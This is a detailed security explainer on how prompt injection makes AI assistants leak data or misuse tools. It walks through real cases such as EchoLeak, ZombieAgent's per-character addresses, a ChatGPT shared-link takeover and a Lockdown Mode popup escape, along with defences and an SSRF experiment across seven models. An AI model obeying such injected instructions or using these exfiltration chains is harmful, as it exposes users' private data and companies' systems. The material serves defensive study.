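Copilot's link filter failed in EchoLeak because it searched for one text pattern, and Markdown has several ways to write the same link. The parser that turns Markdown into HTML has to recognize all of them for the links to work, and it converts each into the same kind of link or image with an address. A check after parsing therefore needs to examine only the address. The check should also discard every element that isn't on a short list of permitted ones, since a list of forbidden elements will miss something, as Copilot's preview missed style sheets.

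The check must also run before the browser can act on the reply. Chrome for Developers' *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (2025), which Google published well before SearchLeak, tells developers to treat a model's output like text from an unknown user. Each time a new piece arrives, they should run everything received so far through a sanitizer, a program that removes dangerous HTML, because a dangerous tag may be split between two pieces that each look harmless. If the sanitizer removes anything, the page should stop displaying the reply.

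The same guidance recommends a streaming parser, which holds back text until its formatting is clear. For example, an asterisk may begin a list item or a word in italics, so the parser waits for the next characters. The delay is usually too short to notice.

Chrome's advice is mainly about scripts, and a developer who copied its example could still leak data through images. Sanitizers commonly keep ordinary images because they are harmless on most websites. The example also runs the sanitizer before the parser turns Markdown into HTML. A Markdown image is still plain text at that stage, so the sanitizer has nothing to remove. To stop the leak, the page has to check each image's address after parsing and before loading the image. It could also show the text as it arrives and hold back all images until the reply is complete. Anna could then read her summary immediately and wait a few seconds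 for any pictures.

Reddy and Gujral compare a wider range of defences against EchoLeak. They expect that a strict CSP or a list of permitted addresses would stop the automatic leak, but that labels marking outside text as untrusted would not. They ran no experiments to test this. They also suggest that Copilot should leave email from outside the company out of its answers unless the user asks for it. That would have stopped EchoLeak at the start, but much of the email people want summarised comes from customers and suppliers.

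A strict CSP needs more than a short list of trusted companies. Varonis advises treating any allowed host that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data. Someone therefore has to check what every service on each allowed host does, and check again when another team adds one. Nobody can realistically do this for an entry that allows every subdomain of bing.com.

Narrower allowlist entries would help. If Copilot needs thumbnails from Bing, Microsoft can put them on a host that serves only stored pictures and allow only that host. It could also require image search requests to include a secret value from Bing's own page, as forms do to prevent CSRF. An image tag in a Copilot reply could not supply that value, so Bing would not fetch the address. But direct links to an image search from other websites would stop working, and the team that runs Bing would have to accept those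 broken links to protect a different product.

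## Limiting the addresses an assistant may contact

Checks on the chat page cover only the requests that a user's browser makes. An assistant with a browsing tool also sends requests from its provider's servers, where the page's CSP has no effect. If a stranger's email tricks Anna's assistant into opening a web address that contains her security code, the code leaks before the reply reaches her screen.

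*The Trifecta*, a report from the security company Tenable, says Google had restricted images and links in Gemini's replies. The researchers instead got Gemini's browsing tool to send the user's saved information and location to their server. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the protections against image leaks did not apply to that tool, and Gemini did not ask the user before sending the data. Google has since fixed the flaw.

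In both places the private text leaves inside an address, so the same kinds of control can work in both.

### Lists of permitted domains

A domain allowlist lets the assistant contact certain websites and no others. It stops the simplest attack, in which the address belongs to a server that the attacker set up for the purpose. As the Copilot attacks showed, it fails when an attacker can collect data through a website on the list. Willison has recorded demonstrations in other products:

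- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores answers contained in a web address, so researchers could copy dozens of emails into a form of their own.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed webhook.site by default. That site lets anyone create an address and see every request sent to it.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, allowed Anthropic's own programming interface. PromptArmor made the agent upload a user's files there with the attacker's key, so they landed in the attacker's account.
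- Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

The companies involved fixed the Superhuman and Salesforce flaws.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two further arguments against relying on such lists. Many reputable websites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can miss the real destination. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) had shown this in ChatGPT, whose link check always allowed bing.com. Bing links to each search result through a bing.com address that redirects to the site, so an attacker only had to get a site into Bing's results. Checking every redirect would block this route, but not the one through Google Forms.

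OpenAI also argues that a list strict enough to be safe leaves out most of the web, so users see frequent warnings and learn to click through them. This is a good reason not to depend on a list in a general assistant. The argument is much weaker for a shop's chatbot that reads only the shop's help pages, because a list of one domain would rarely interrupt users.

Some tools also restrict which HTTP methods, or types of web request, the assistant may use. OpenAI's Codex has settings for both permitted domains and permitted methods. Allowing only GET, the method for reading a page, would block an ordinary file upload. It would not have protected Superhuman's users, because the form accepted data through GET.

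### Image proxies and warnings

With an image proxy, the assistant company's server fetches each picture and passes it to the browser. This hides the user's network address from the picture's host. But the proxy still requests the address the model wrote, so any secret in that address reaches the attacker's log. EchoLeak used a Teams service in this way. A proxy prevents the leak only if it refuses suspicious addresses, but it gives the company one place to check images for its website and all its apps.

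Gemini avoids the problem by not displaying external images, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Losing these images matters little in an email summary, but more when a user is planning a holiday. For links, Gemini uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspect links with the words "suspicious link removed". Such a check may miss a new dangerous website, or a reputable one that an attacker can use to collect data.

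Asking the user to approve an address keeps more features available. In 2024 Google's Colab, a service for writing and running code, put a confirmation page in front of outgoing links, but Embrace The Red found that it exempted Google's own domains. Even without exemptions, a warning helps only if the user can recognise what data is about to be sent. Anna might notice her security code at the end of an address, but she probably would not notice that the choice between two ordinary addresses revealed one of its digits.

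### Addresses the model did not write

Another approach is to stop the model from composing addresses. Claude's web_fetch tool opens only addresses that the user has entered or that Claude's search tool has returned. If Claude follows an attacker's instruction to add Anna's code to an address, the resulting address fits neither case, so the tool won't open it.

Willison (2026) explains that the rule originally had a gap because the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Researcher Ayush Paul built a website that told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, with each page offering the next set of letters. Paul's server logged the path, which revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by preventing the tool from following links on fetched pages. Claude can now open a source linked in an article only if the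 user pastes the address or a search finds it.

ChatGPT had a similar weakness. OpenAI had restricted it to opening addresses exactly as given. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes a way around this restriction that needed only an email to the victim. The email contained a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space character. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, it read the email, found the private text the attacker wanted and opened the matching address for each character in turn. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user had no chance to stop them.

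Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a separate address for each character in each position. A text of up to *b* characters needs 26*b* addresses for letters and 10*b* for digits, so a six-digit code needs 60.

Radware extended the attack by showing that a shared file could plant a memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email and follow its instructions every time the user sent a message. OpenAI had tried to prevent memory and connectors from being used together by blocking memory in any chat that had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connector. Radware also showed that the attack could spread by sending addresses from the victim's inbox to a server that would email the same instructions to each address.

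Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening a link found in an email unless the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it. An attacker could therefore no longer simply invent a set of addresses and email them.

### OpenAI's check against a public index

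OpenAI explained the index on 28 January 2026. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. The assistant prepares to load an address automatically, for example to read an article or display a picture.
3. The system compares the whole address with the crawler's records.
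4. If it finds an exact match, the assistant loads the address without asking.
5. If it finds no match, it either tells the assistant to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The assistant then opens the link only if the user chooses to.

If the crawler found an address without seeing Anna's data, the address is unlikely to contain her data. This is a better test than whether the website is reputable, because it also works on websites that accept data from anyone. Users will see unnecessary warnings mostly for unusual links, such as a page published this morning or a private link to a shared document, because these may not be in the index. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the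 user has typed earlier in the chat, which would remove some of these warnings.

OpenAI says the method is meant only to prevent the assistant from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions, that a website won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general.

The check also protects only the features that use it. OpenAI applies it to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in deep research. Rehberger sees a risk that some OpenAI developers won't know about the check and will leave it out of what they build. ChatGPT's earlier link check was missing from some ChatGPT apps.

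### How much can still leak

An attacker can still send information by controlling which public page the assistant opens. OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger, who described the trick in 2023, notes that a large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit.

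A choice among *n* pages carries log₂(*n*) bits, so each fetch from a set of 36 pages carries about 5.17 bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 19.93 bits, so the attacker needs at least four fetches (19.93 / 5.17 ≈ 3.86). Using only four requires a scheme that maps each code to a sequence of four pages. The simpler method of one page per digit takes six fetches.

To make this harder, Rehberger suggests that the assistant either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no request to the attacker, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. Tenable had already noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT answered from a stored copy when asked about an address it had opened before.

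Either measure disrupts the one-page-per-digit method, because about 85% of six-digit codes repeat a digit. But if Anna's code is 314159, the server still receives requests for 3, 1, 4, 5 and 9, in that order. An attacker who knows that the code has six digits and that repeats don't arrive has only 15 codes left to try.

A better scheme avoids repeats. The table shows the fewest fetches an attacker needs to send any six-digit code if every code takes the same number of fetches.

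| Public pages | Repeat visits reach the attacker | Attacker knows the order | Codes that can be told apart | Fetches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Yes | Yes | 36⁴ = 1,679,616 | 4 |
| 36 | No | Yes | 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 | 4 |
| 36 | No | No | 1,947,792 sets of six pages | 6 |
| 1,001 | No | Yes | 1,001 × 1,000 = 1,001,000 | 2 |

A ban on repeat visits therefore does little to protect a short code, but it protects longer texts better because it limits how much a given set of pages can carry. With 36 pages, the limit is 36 bits per session if the attacker cannot tell the order of visits, since each page is either opened or not. If the attacker knows the order, the limit is about 140 bits, or roughly 27 random letters and digits. The attacker can raise the limit by getting more pages into the index, and Rehberger thinks thousands would be possible.

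These figures exclude anything the attacker could learn from the timing of requests, and they apply only to a model that follows the scheme without mistakes. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a test agent in which splitting a secret over several requests reduced first-try leakage by 73% but evaded checks that looked at each request separately. A monitor therefore needs to examine the whole series of requests. For example, forty visits to one obscure blog during an email summary would be suspicious even if every address was public.

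The exact-address check still makes large thefts much harder. A single address could otherwise carry a paragraph of Anna's email, but with the check in place, a thief using one page per character needs about a thousand fetches to steal a thousand characters. Short secrets remain exposed, such as a login code or a yes-or-no answer about whether a company has received a takeover offer.

### Lockdown Mode

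If the assistant read every page from a copy stored in advance, none of these requests would reach the attacker. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare customers, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI designed it for people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it.

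The mode turns features off by fixed rules, so its main restrictions do not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gives these limits:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | No images from the web, and replies may not display any; users can still upload and generate them |
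| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even with the user's approval |
| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them; users can still upload them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workplaces | The administrator decides |
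| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

OpenAI advises workplace administrators to enable only apps they trust, and to allow an app to make changes only if they know who will see the results. Suppose Anna's assistant can post in a company chat channel that an outside contractor reads. A malicious document could make the assistant post her private files there. The contractor could then read them, even though the assistant never contacted an unfamiliar address. Limiting the assistant to reading from a trusted app is safer, though what it reads may still leak through another app.

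In Lockdown Mode, malicious instructions can still enter the conversation through a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not promise that data cannot escape, since enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features may let it out.

Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it easier to leave on the rest of the time. But Anna is most likely to turn it off when she needs live access to her mailbox or the web, which is also when a stranger's email or web page can do the most damage.

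## Running model-written web pages inside the chat interface

ChatGPT can write a small web page and run it inside the chat, even in Lockdown Mode. If a user asks for help comparing phone contracts, the reply can include a calculator with sliders and a chart that changes as the user moves them.

A model-written web page is harder to make safe than formatted text. When a reply needs only headings, links and pictures, a sanitizer can remove every script, but an interactive page such as a calculator doesn't work without its script. Scanning the script first helps little, because code can assemble its real instructions after it starts. The company that provides the assistant therefore has to run the code and assume that an attacker wrote it. An attacker may have influenced the code indirectly, through hidden instructions in an email, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat.

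### Replies that ran in the main page

In 2024, DeepSeek's chat site displayed the model's output as live HTML in its main page, so a script in a reply ran with the site's own origin. In Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, Johann Rehberger explains that such a script could read the login token the site kept in the browser's local storage, and that an attacker needed only this token to take over the session.

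Rehberger's prompt contained the script in encoded form and had the model decode it, according to Kowatek's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI*. A filter that searched incoming text for scripts would have found only letters and digits, so the site needed to check the model's output. DeepSeek also accepted uploaded documents, and an attacker could have hidden the same prompt in one. Rehberger's attack was a demonstration, and the flaw was patched by 9 December 2024, according to Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024).

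The security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2 September 2026) describes a flaw in a chatbot module for Drupal, a program that runs many websites. The module did not sufficiently clean the model's output, so a prompt injection hidden in a site's editorial content could lead to cross-site scripting (XSS). Drupal rated the flaw 10 out of 25, partly because an attacker needed broad permissions and the site had to use an uncommon setup. Versions 1.3.13 and 1.4.8 fixed it.

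It was the third such advisory for the same Drupal project in nine months. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), published in December, says the project did not sufficiently filter the model's responses. In June 2026, Drupal reported a similar fault in previews of model-written HTML. A project has to clean model output everywhere it displays it, and the June advisory alone names four components. Drupal knew of no public exploit code for any of the three flaws.

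A fourth advisory, Drupal's *SA-CONTRIB-2026-076* (2026), shows how a stranger could use such a flaw in a separate add-on against a site's staff. The add-on sends an article and its comments to a model, which writes a report on how well the article will do in search engines. The add-on turned the report into HTML without filtering it, so a comment could make the model include a script that would run when a privileged user opened the report. Version 1.1.3 fixed the flaw in July.

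Chat programs that companies host themselves have had the same fault. OSV's *GHSA-9f4f-jv96-8766* (2026) describes a case in Open WebUI, where HTML in a chat message could run as a script and take over a viewer's account. In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, ferreiraklet combined a fault in how an unnamed company's chatbot displayed replies with a missing access check in another of the company's services. Users lost their session tokens by asking the chatbot an ordinary question.

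### What a sandboxed frame contains

Cleaning the output would have prevented all of these flaws, but it would also have broken Anna's calculator. A sandboxed frame lets the calculator's script run while limiting what it can reach. At the strictest setting, the browser runs no scripts in the frame, submits no forms and opens no new windows. The developer then restores only the permissions the page needs, and the calculator needs permission to run scripts and probably no others.

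The sandbox normally also gives the page an origin that matches no other, so the same-origin policy keeps its script out of the chat page. If a developer turns this protection off and serves the frame from the same origin as the chat page, the script could access the chat page and remove its own sandbox. Serving the frame from a separate domain guards against that mistake. A subdomain is weaker because of the risk of session fixation.

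DeepSeek now appears to run model-written pages on a separate domain. GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists it as a flaw that scripts from DeepSeek can run on run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com, but the entry is marked as disputed because some people say DeepSeek intended this. They have a good case, because the script in Rehberger's attack ran on chat.deepseek.com, where the login token was stored, and a script on the other domain cannot read that site's storage.

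A frame cannot, however, keep the conversation out of a page when the model writing that page has already read the conversation. If a stranger's email influences the model, the model can write Anna's security code into the calculator's source. The page can then leak the security code if it has a way to send data out. Browser sandboxing does not by itself block requests for images or other outside resources, so the company has to restrict those separately. ChatGPT intercepts a preview's outside requests and asks the user to approve them, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026).

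### The shared-link takeover

In October 2026, the security company Parameter found a way to bypass ChatGPT's frame without breaking it. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a link to a shared conversation could run the researchers' code in the logged-in session of anyone who opened it.

The conversation contained an HTML preview and an interactive graph. The preview ran in a restricted frame at another web address, and its code could not read the ChatGPT page around it. The graph was one of ChatGPT's own features, so it ran in the main page. ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a mathematics library that includes an on-screen keyboard, to draw it. Loading the library also started a listener in the main page for messages about the keyboard.

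Browsers let frames send messages to each other even when neither can read the other's page. For example, a preview might tell the main page how much room it needs. The browser labels each message with the sender's origin, and the receiving code decides whether to trust the message. MathLive's listener accepted messages from any origin.

One kind of message could change the keyboard's layout, and a layout could include HTML. The preview sent a layout that the researchers had written, then a second message that made the keyboard appear. MathLive passed the layout's HTML through a function named createHTML, which looked as though it might clean the HTML but only marked it as trusted, and then inserted it into the main page. MathLive was a confused deputy because it used the main page's authority on behalf of a frame that had none.

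Browsers do not run script tags inserted in this way, so the researchers' HTML created a new frame with its contents written into the frame's own tag. Unless a developer sandboxes such a frame, it takes the origin of the page that created it, so this one had chatgpt.com's origin.

ChatGPT's Content Security Policy (CSP) still blocked scripts written directly into the frame, but it allowed scripts from YouTube. One YouTube service could return information as a script that called a function named in the request. If the name was invalid, the service rejected it but still returned a script, with the name copied in before the error message. The researchers put code where the name should go, and YouTube sent it back. The browser ran the code because it came from an approved address.

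The researchers' earlier attempts show how little each part could do alone. Their first version sent the messages from a ChatGPT app that the victim would have had to connect. They then moved the HTML into a file attached to the conversation. When they shared that conversation publicly, the attachment survived but the graph did not, so the attachment could still send its messages but nothing received them. A graph without the preview was also harmless, because it had a listener but no hostile sender. OpenAI could therefore have reviewed the two features separately and found nothing wrong with either.

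The final version put the graph and the preview directly into the conversation. The most reliable form required the victim to open the link and click ChatGPT's "Preview" button. The researchers then made the preview open automatically, so the victim only had to open the link. They reproduced this three times in a separate account, and their code ran after about 4.5 seconds.

Cornelißen reports that the code read the session token, then listed the victim's recent chats and opened a private one. It sent part of that chat to the researchers' server. It could also call the same functions as ChatGPT's own page, which gave it the powers of a stolen session. Parameter ran the test between separate accounts and did not report any real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

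Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the highest category. By 26 October, both versions of ChatGPT's web interface then in use rejected the messages. OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers rather low for such a serious flaw.

### Popups that escaped Lockdown Mode

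A month before Parameter's report, OpenAI had fixed another flaw in the HTML preview. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that a preview could open a popup window outside the sandbox. The popup also bypassed Lockdown Mode, which is meant to stop data from leaving a conversation. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different vulnerabilities in the same component (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026).

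ChatGPT ran each preview in two nested, sandboxed frames. OpenAI let these frames open popups that weren't sandboxed. To control this, ChatGPT replaced the browser's window-opening function with its own version, which asked the user first.

The replacement covered only one frame. Every frame gets its own copy of the browser's standard functions, so Bukhteyev's page created another frame inside itself and used the unchanged copy there. A page's code can bypass a replaced function because both are part of the same running page, but the browser enforces sandbox restrictions from outside the page, where its code can't bypass them.

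An ordinary browser usually requires a click before it opens a popup. ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app according to Loupia's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* (2026), opened one without a click. In Check Point's demonstration, a malicious custom GPT sent the whole conversation to the attacker's server while the user was chatting with it, and needed no other action from the user.

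The popup could also deceive people because it kept the ChatGPT icon and showed a title the attacker chose, so a fake "ChatGPT update" looked real. In the desktop app, the user still had to click to download the malware, but a browser might download it automatically. Victims who opened a malicious shared chat in a browser did not need a ChatGPT account. In another demonstration, Check Point signed the user out of the app and showed a fake login page.

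On 18 September 2026 OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed both popup permissions from the outer frame. A nested frame cannot have permissions that the outer one lacks, so the change also covers any frame that a preview creates. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its servers. Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked, then published its findings on 5 November. Duggan notes that Check Point described no real attacks.

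### Rules for previews and the pages around them

OpenAI kept model-written HTML out of its main page, following the basic rule that DeepSeek had broken. OpenAI's two flaws suggest four more rules.

| Rule | DeepSeek, 2024 | Shared-link takeover | Lockdown Mode flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run model-written pages only in a sandboxed frame on another domain | Stops it | Already in place | Already in place |
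| Check the sender of every message between frames | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Give previews no popup permissions | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Allow no scripts from services that repeat their input | No effect | Stops the script but not the inserted HTML | No effect |
| Put shared chats on an origin with no login | No effect | The script runs but finds no session | No effect on the theft by a custom GPT |

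Checking the sender takes the least effort of these defenses, but a developer can get it wrong. When a sandboxed frame has no normal origin, the browser gives the origin of its messages as "null", so a page that accepts "null" accepts messages from every such frame. The page should also check that the message came from the frame it expects. Limiting what a message may contain also helps. For example, if a preview needs to report its height, the main page can accept a number and reject everything else.

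The check also has to cover listeners that come with other companies' libraries. A developer who added MathLive to draw graphs had little reason to examine its keyboard. OpenAI could look for such listeners by loading each feature and listing every message listener in the main page.

Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI Atlas Browser* describes a similar flaw on another OpenAI site, forums.openai.com, where the handling of messages between pages led to XSS. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave pages on many OpenAI domains access to privileged functions, so a script on the forum could call them too. The researchers needed several days to find the flaw, partly because their automated tool had not found one quickly.

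Without popup permissions, a link in a preview cannot open a new tab. This might annoy Anna if her calculator listed phone contracts with links to the sellers. The preview could instead send the address to the main page, which would show it to her and open it if she agreed. The main page would have to check the address as it would any other link the model wrote.

The script allowlist, like the image hosts in the Copilot attacks, takes more work to keep safe because YouTube runs many services. A website can avoid this work by approving individual scripts instead of whole domains. For example, the server can put a new random value on each genuine script tag and tell the browser to run only scripts with that value. The researchers' tag would not have had the value, so the browser would not have loaded their script from YouTube. A site that only needs to show a video can usually embed YouTube's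 player in a frame without allowing any YouTube scripts in its own page.

Removing YouTube from the allowlist would not have fixed the underlying fault, as The Hacker News points out. The preview could still have put HTML into the main page, possibly to show a fake login form at ChatGPT's real address.

Serving shared chats from a separate origin would limit the harm from undiscovered flaws. If OpenAI had used a domain where nobody logs in, the researchers' new frame would have run under that domain's origin, where there are no private chats to read. Readers would, however, have to switch to the main site to continue a conversation. Chats shared only within a company would also need a login, though the server could issue a pass that opens only one chat.

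This separation protects Anna when she opens someone else's chat, but it doesn't help with a preview in her own chat, which she has to view while logged in. If a stranger's email makes the model write a malicious preview there, the safety of her account depends on the frame's permissions and on how the main page handles messages.

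## How model output reaches databases, internal servers and command lines

Unlike a model-written page, which runs in the user's browser and can be confined to a frame there, a tool call runs on the company's servers, often with access to a database or a private network. Any limits on it therefore have to come from the company's code and network.

### The orchestrator's loop

The orchestrator answers a request by repeating a few steps:

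1. It assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the conversation and a description of each tool.
2. It sends the input to the model.
3. It searches the output for a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments.
4. It runs the function with those arguments.
5. It adds the result to the input and goes back to step 2. When the output contains no tool call, it shows the output to the user as the answer.

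An attacker's text can enter this loop through the conversation or a tool's result and come out as an argument to a tool call. Suppose a shop's assistant can read reviews and open web pages, and an attacker posts a review saying that a product's manual is at an address inside the shop's private network. The orchestrator adds the review to the input, and the model then outputs a call to the page-opening tool with that address as its argument. The orchestrator usually checks only that a call is well formed, for example that the address is text, so this call passes. Nothing in the call shows that the address came from a stranger. The programmer who wrote the page-opening function may also have expected only the shop's own code to call it.

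*When Prompts Go Rogue*, by the software company JFrog, calls a prompt injection "isolated" if the model is not connected to anything that can act, and "integrated" if the model's output leads to commands or decisions. An isolated injection can produce a false or offensive answer. JFrog found an integrated one in Vanna.AI, a Python-based tool, where an attacker's prompt could run code.

### Attacks sorted by sink

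Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify attacks on assistants by the web vulnerability each attack ultimately exploits. They found published accounts of how the attack worked for five of the eight classes. They constructed the other three by analogy and tested one themselves.

| Class | What reaches the sink | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database query that the model wrote | Documented |
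| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | A script in the reply, as in DeepSeek's chat site | Documented |
| Template injection | Template code in the reply | Documented |
| Command injection | Extra text in a command line, as in one MCP server | Documented |
| Broken object-level access control (IDOR) | Another customer's record number | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | A forged request that writes to stored memory | Constructed |
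| XML external entity injection (XXE) | A document that tells an XML parser to insert a private file | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | An address inside the private network | Constructed, then tested |

LayerX's report on ChatGPT suggests that CSRF may belong with the documented classes, although LayerX withheld the technical details.

SQL injection changes most when a model is involved, because the model often writes the whole query. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the orchestrator gives the model the user's question and a list of the database's tables, runs whatever query comes back, and gives the model the result to put into words. If a customer asks for her own email address and the model writes a query for every customer's address, the database returns all of them. An attacker can cause this without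 knowing SQL, by asking for the whole table in English.

Pedro and colleagues attacked five open-source applications of this kind, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In all five, text planted in the database could mislead the assistant. For example, a planted job advertisement made it tell users there were no jobs. In four, they also managed to change data through the chat. The fifth, Dataherald, had code that refused such queries whatever the model wrote. Both models are old, but that code would work just as well with a new one.

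Template injection affects programs that fill in standard documents. For example, a template engine takes a letter that begins with "Dear" and a blank, and fills in the customer's name. Many engines also do calculations, so if a template has "7 * 7" between the engine's special brackets, the finished letter says 49. This is safe when the developer writes the template. If the application uses the model's reply as the template, an attacker can get the model to write the brackets, and a malicious expression inside them may run a program on the server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take their example from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose automated search for such flaws in AI agents has led to 23 entries in the public catalogue. Developers can prevent the attack by keeping the template fixed and inserting the reply into one of its blanks.

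In the access-control example, from Sumit Shah's 2025 account, a shop's public chatbot looked up any order number a visitor gave it without checking whose order it was. It revealed other customers' email and delivery addresses. Each order number was three fixed letters and six digits, so there were only a million to try, and the shop did not limit attempts.

### TicketOracle

To test server-side request forgery (SSRF), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a website with an assistant that answers questions about concerts. The assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address from the server and returns the start of the response. The server also runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. This service accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders cannot reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can.

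The attacker can use the chat and post reviews, and can guess common administrative addresses. In every scenario the attacker supplies the full address, and the model only has to pass it on:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks the assistant to contact a numbered port on the server, to find out whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak:** the assistant fetches the list of users, with their phone numbers and addresses.
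- **State change:** the assistant opens an address that deletes a user and reports the result.
- **Blind request:** the assistant triggers a similar change at an address that returns nothing, so the researchers confirm it from a server log.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user later asks what people thought of the concert.

The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They also tested a version of the assistant whose prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. With these rules, every direct attack failed on every model. The table gives the number of successes out of ten. Only the last column shows results with the rules.

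| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
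| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the models. A company that tested its assistant with GPT-5.2 and later switched to Llama would have opened its administrative service to strangers without changing its own code. A model's behaviour in one scenario also does not predict its behaviour in another. Gemini never probed a port but deleted a user every time. Deletion was the most successful direct attack overall, with 50 successes in 70 attempts.

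The columns of zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers, and Claude's refusals went from long explanations to almost one word. Ten attempts under these conditions provide little more evidence than one or two would. Except in the blind scenario, an attack counted as a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the user. If a model had deleted a user and said nothing, the researchers would have recorded a failed attack. They also used simple attacks and did not try to improve them against the models that refused.

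The planted review is a fair test of rules in a prompt. Its text stated that the list of permitted addresses had been extended to include the list of users. Llama followed it six times without the rules and ten times with them. The increase may be due to chance or to extra text that the researchers added to the review to defeat the rules. Either way, the rules did not protect Llama, because the model itself had to apply them and the review included a reason not to apply them.

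The application's part is easier to judge, because every number in the table would be zero if the tool had refused addresses on its own machine. A password on the administrative service would also have protected the users' records, as long as the assistant did not have it, but it would not have stopped port probing. The tool could send only GET requests, which by convention read data without changing it, but the administrative service accepted them for deletions. This mistake is common on ordinary websites, and here it allowed a tool meant for reading to delete data.

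### How common these flaws are

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) was an early survey. Its program, LLMSmith, examined 11 frameworks, the ready-made libraries that developers use to build assistants. It traced paths from the functions that developers use to functions that run code, and found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which let an attacker run code on the server. Most arose because the framework ran code from the model without checking it.

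The researchers then attacked 51 working or apparently working applications and succeeded against 17, taking complete control of the server in 14. These figures don't measure the share of all assistants at risk, because the researchers chose applications that seemed likely to run code. The failed attacks are not very reassuring either, because 13 of the other 34 applications were broken and ten could not run code at all. Only two resisted because of a deliberate protection, which was to run the code in the user's browser instead of on the server. This keeps the server safe, but the first visit is slow because the browser has to download a Python interpreter.

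More recent searches still find such flaws. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 open-source projects, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studies a partial defence for MCP servers, using tool descriptions to make models less likely to trigger such flaws.

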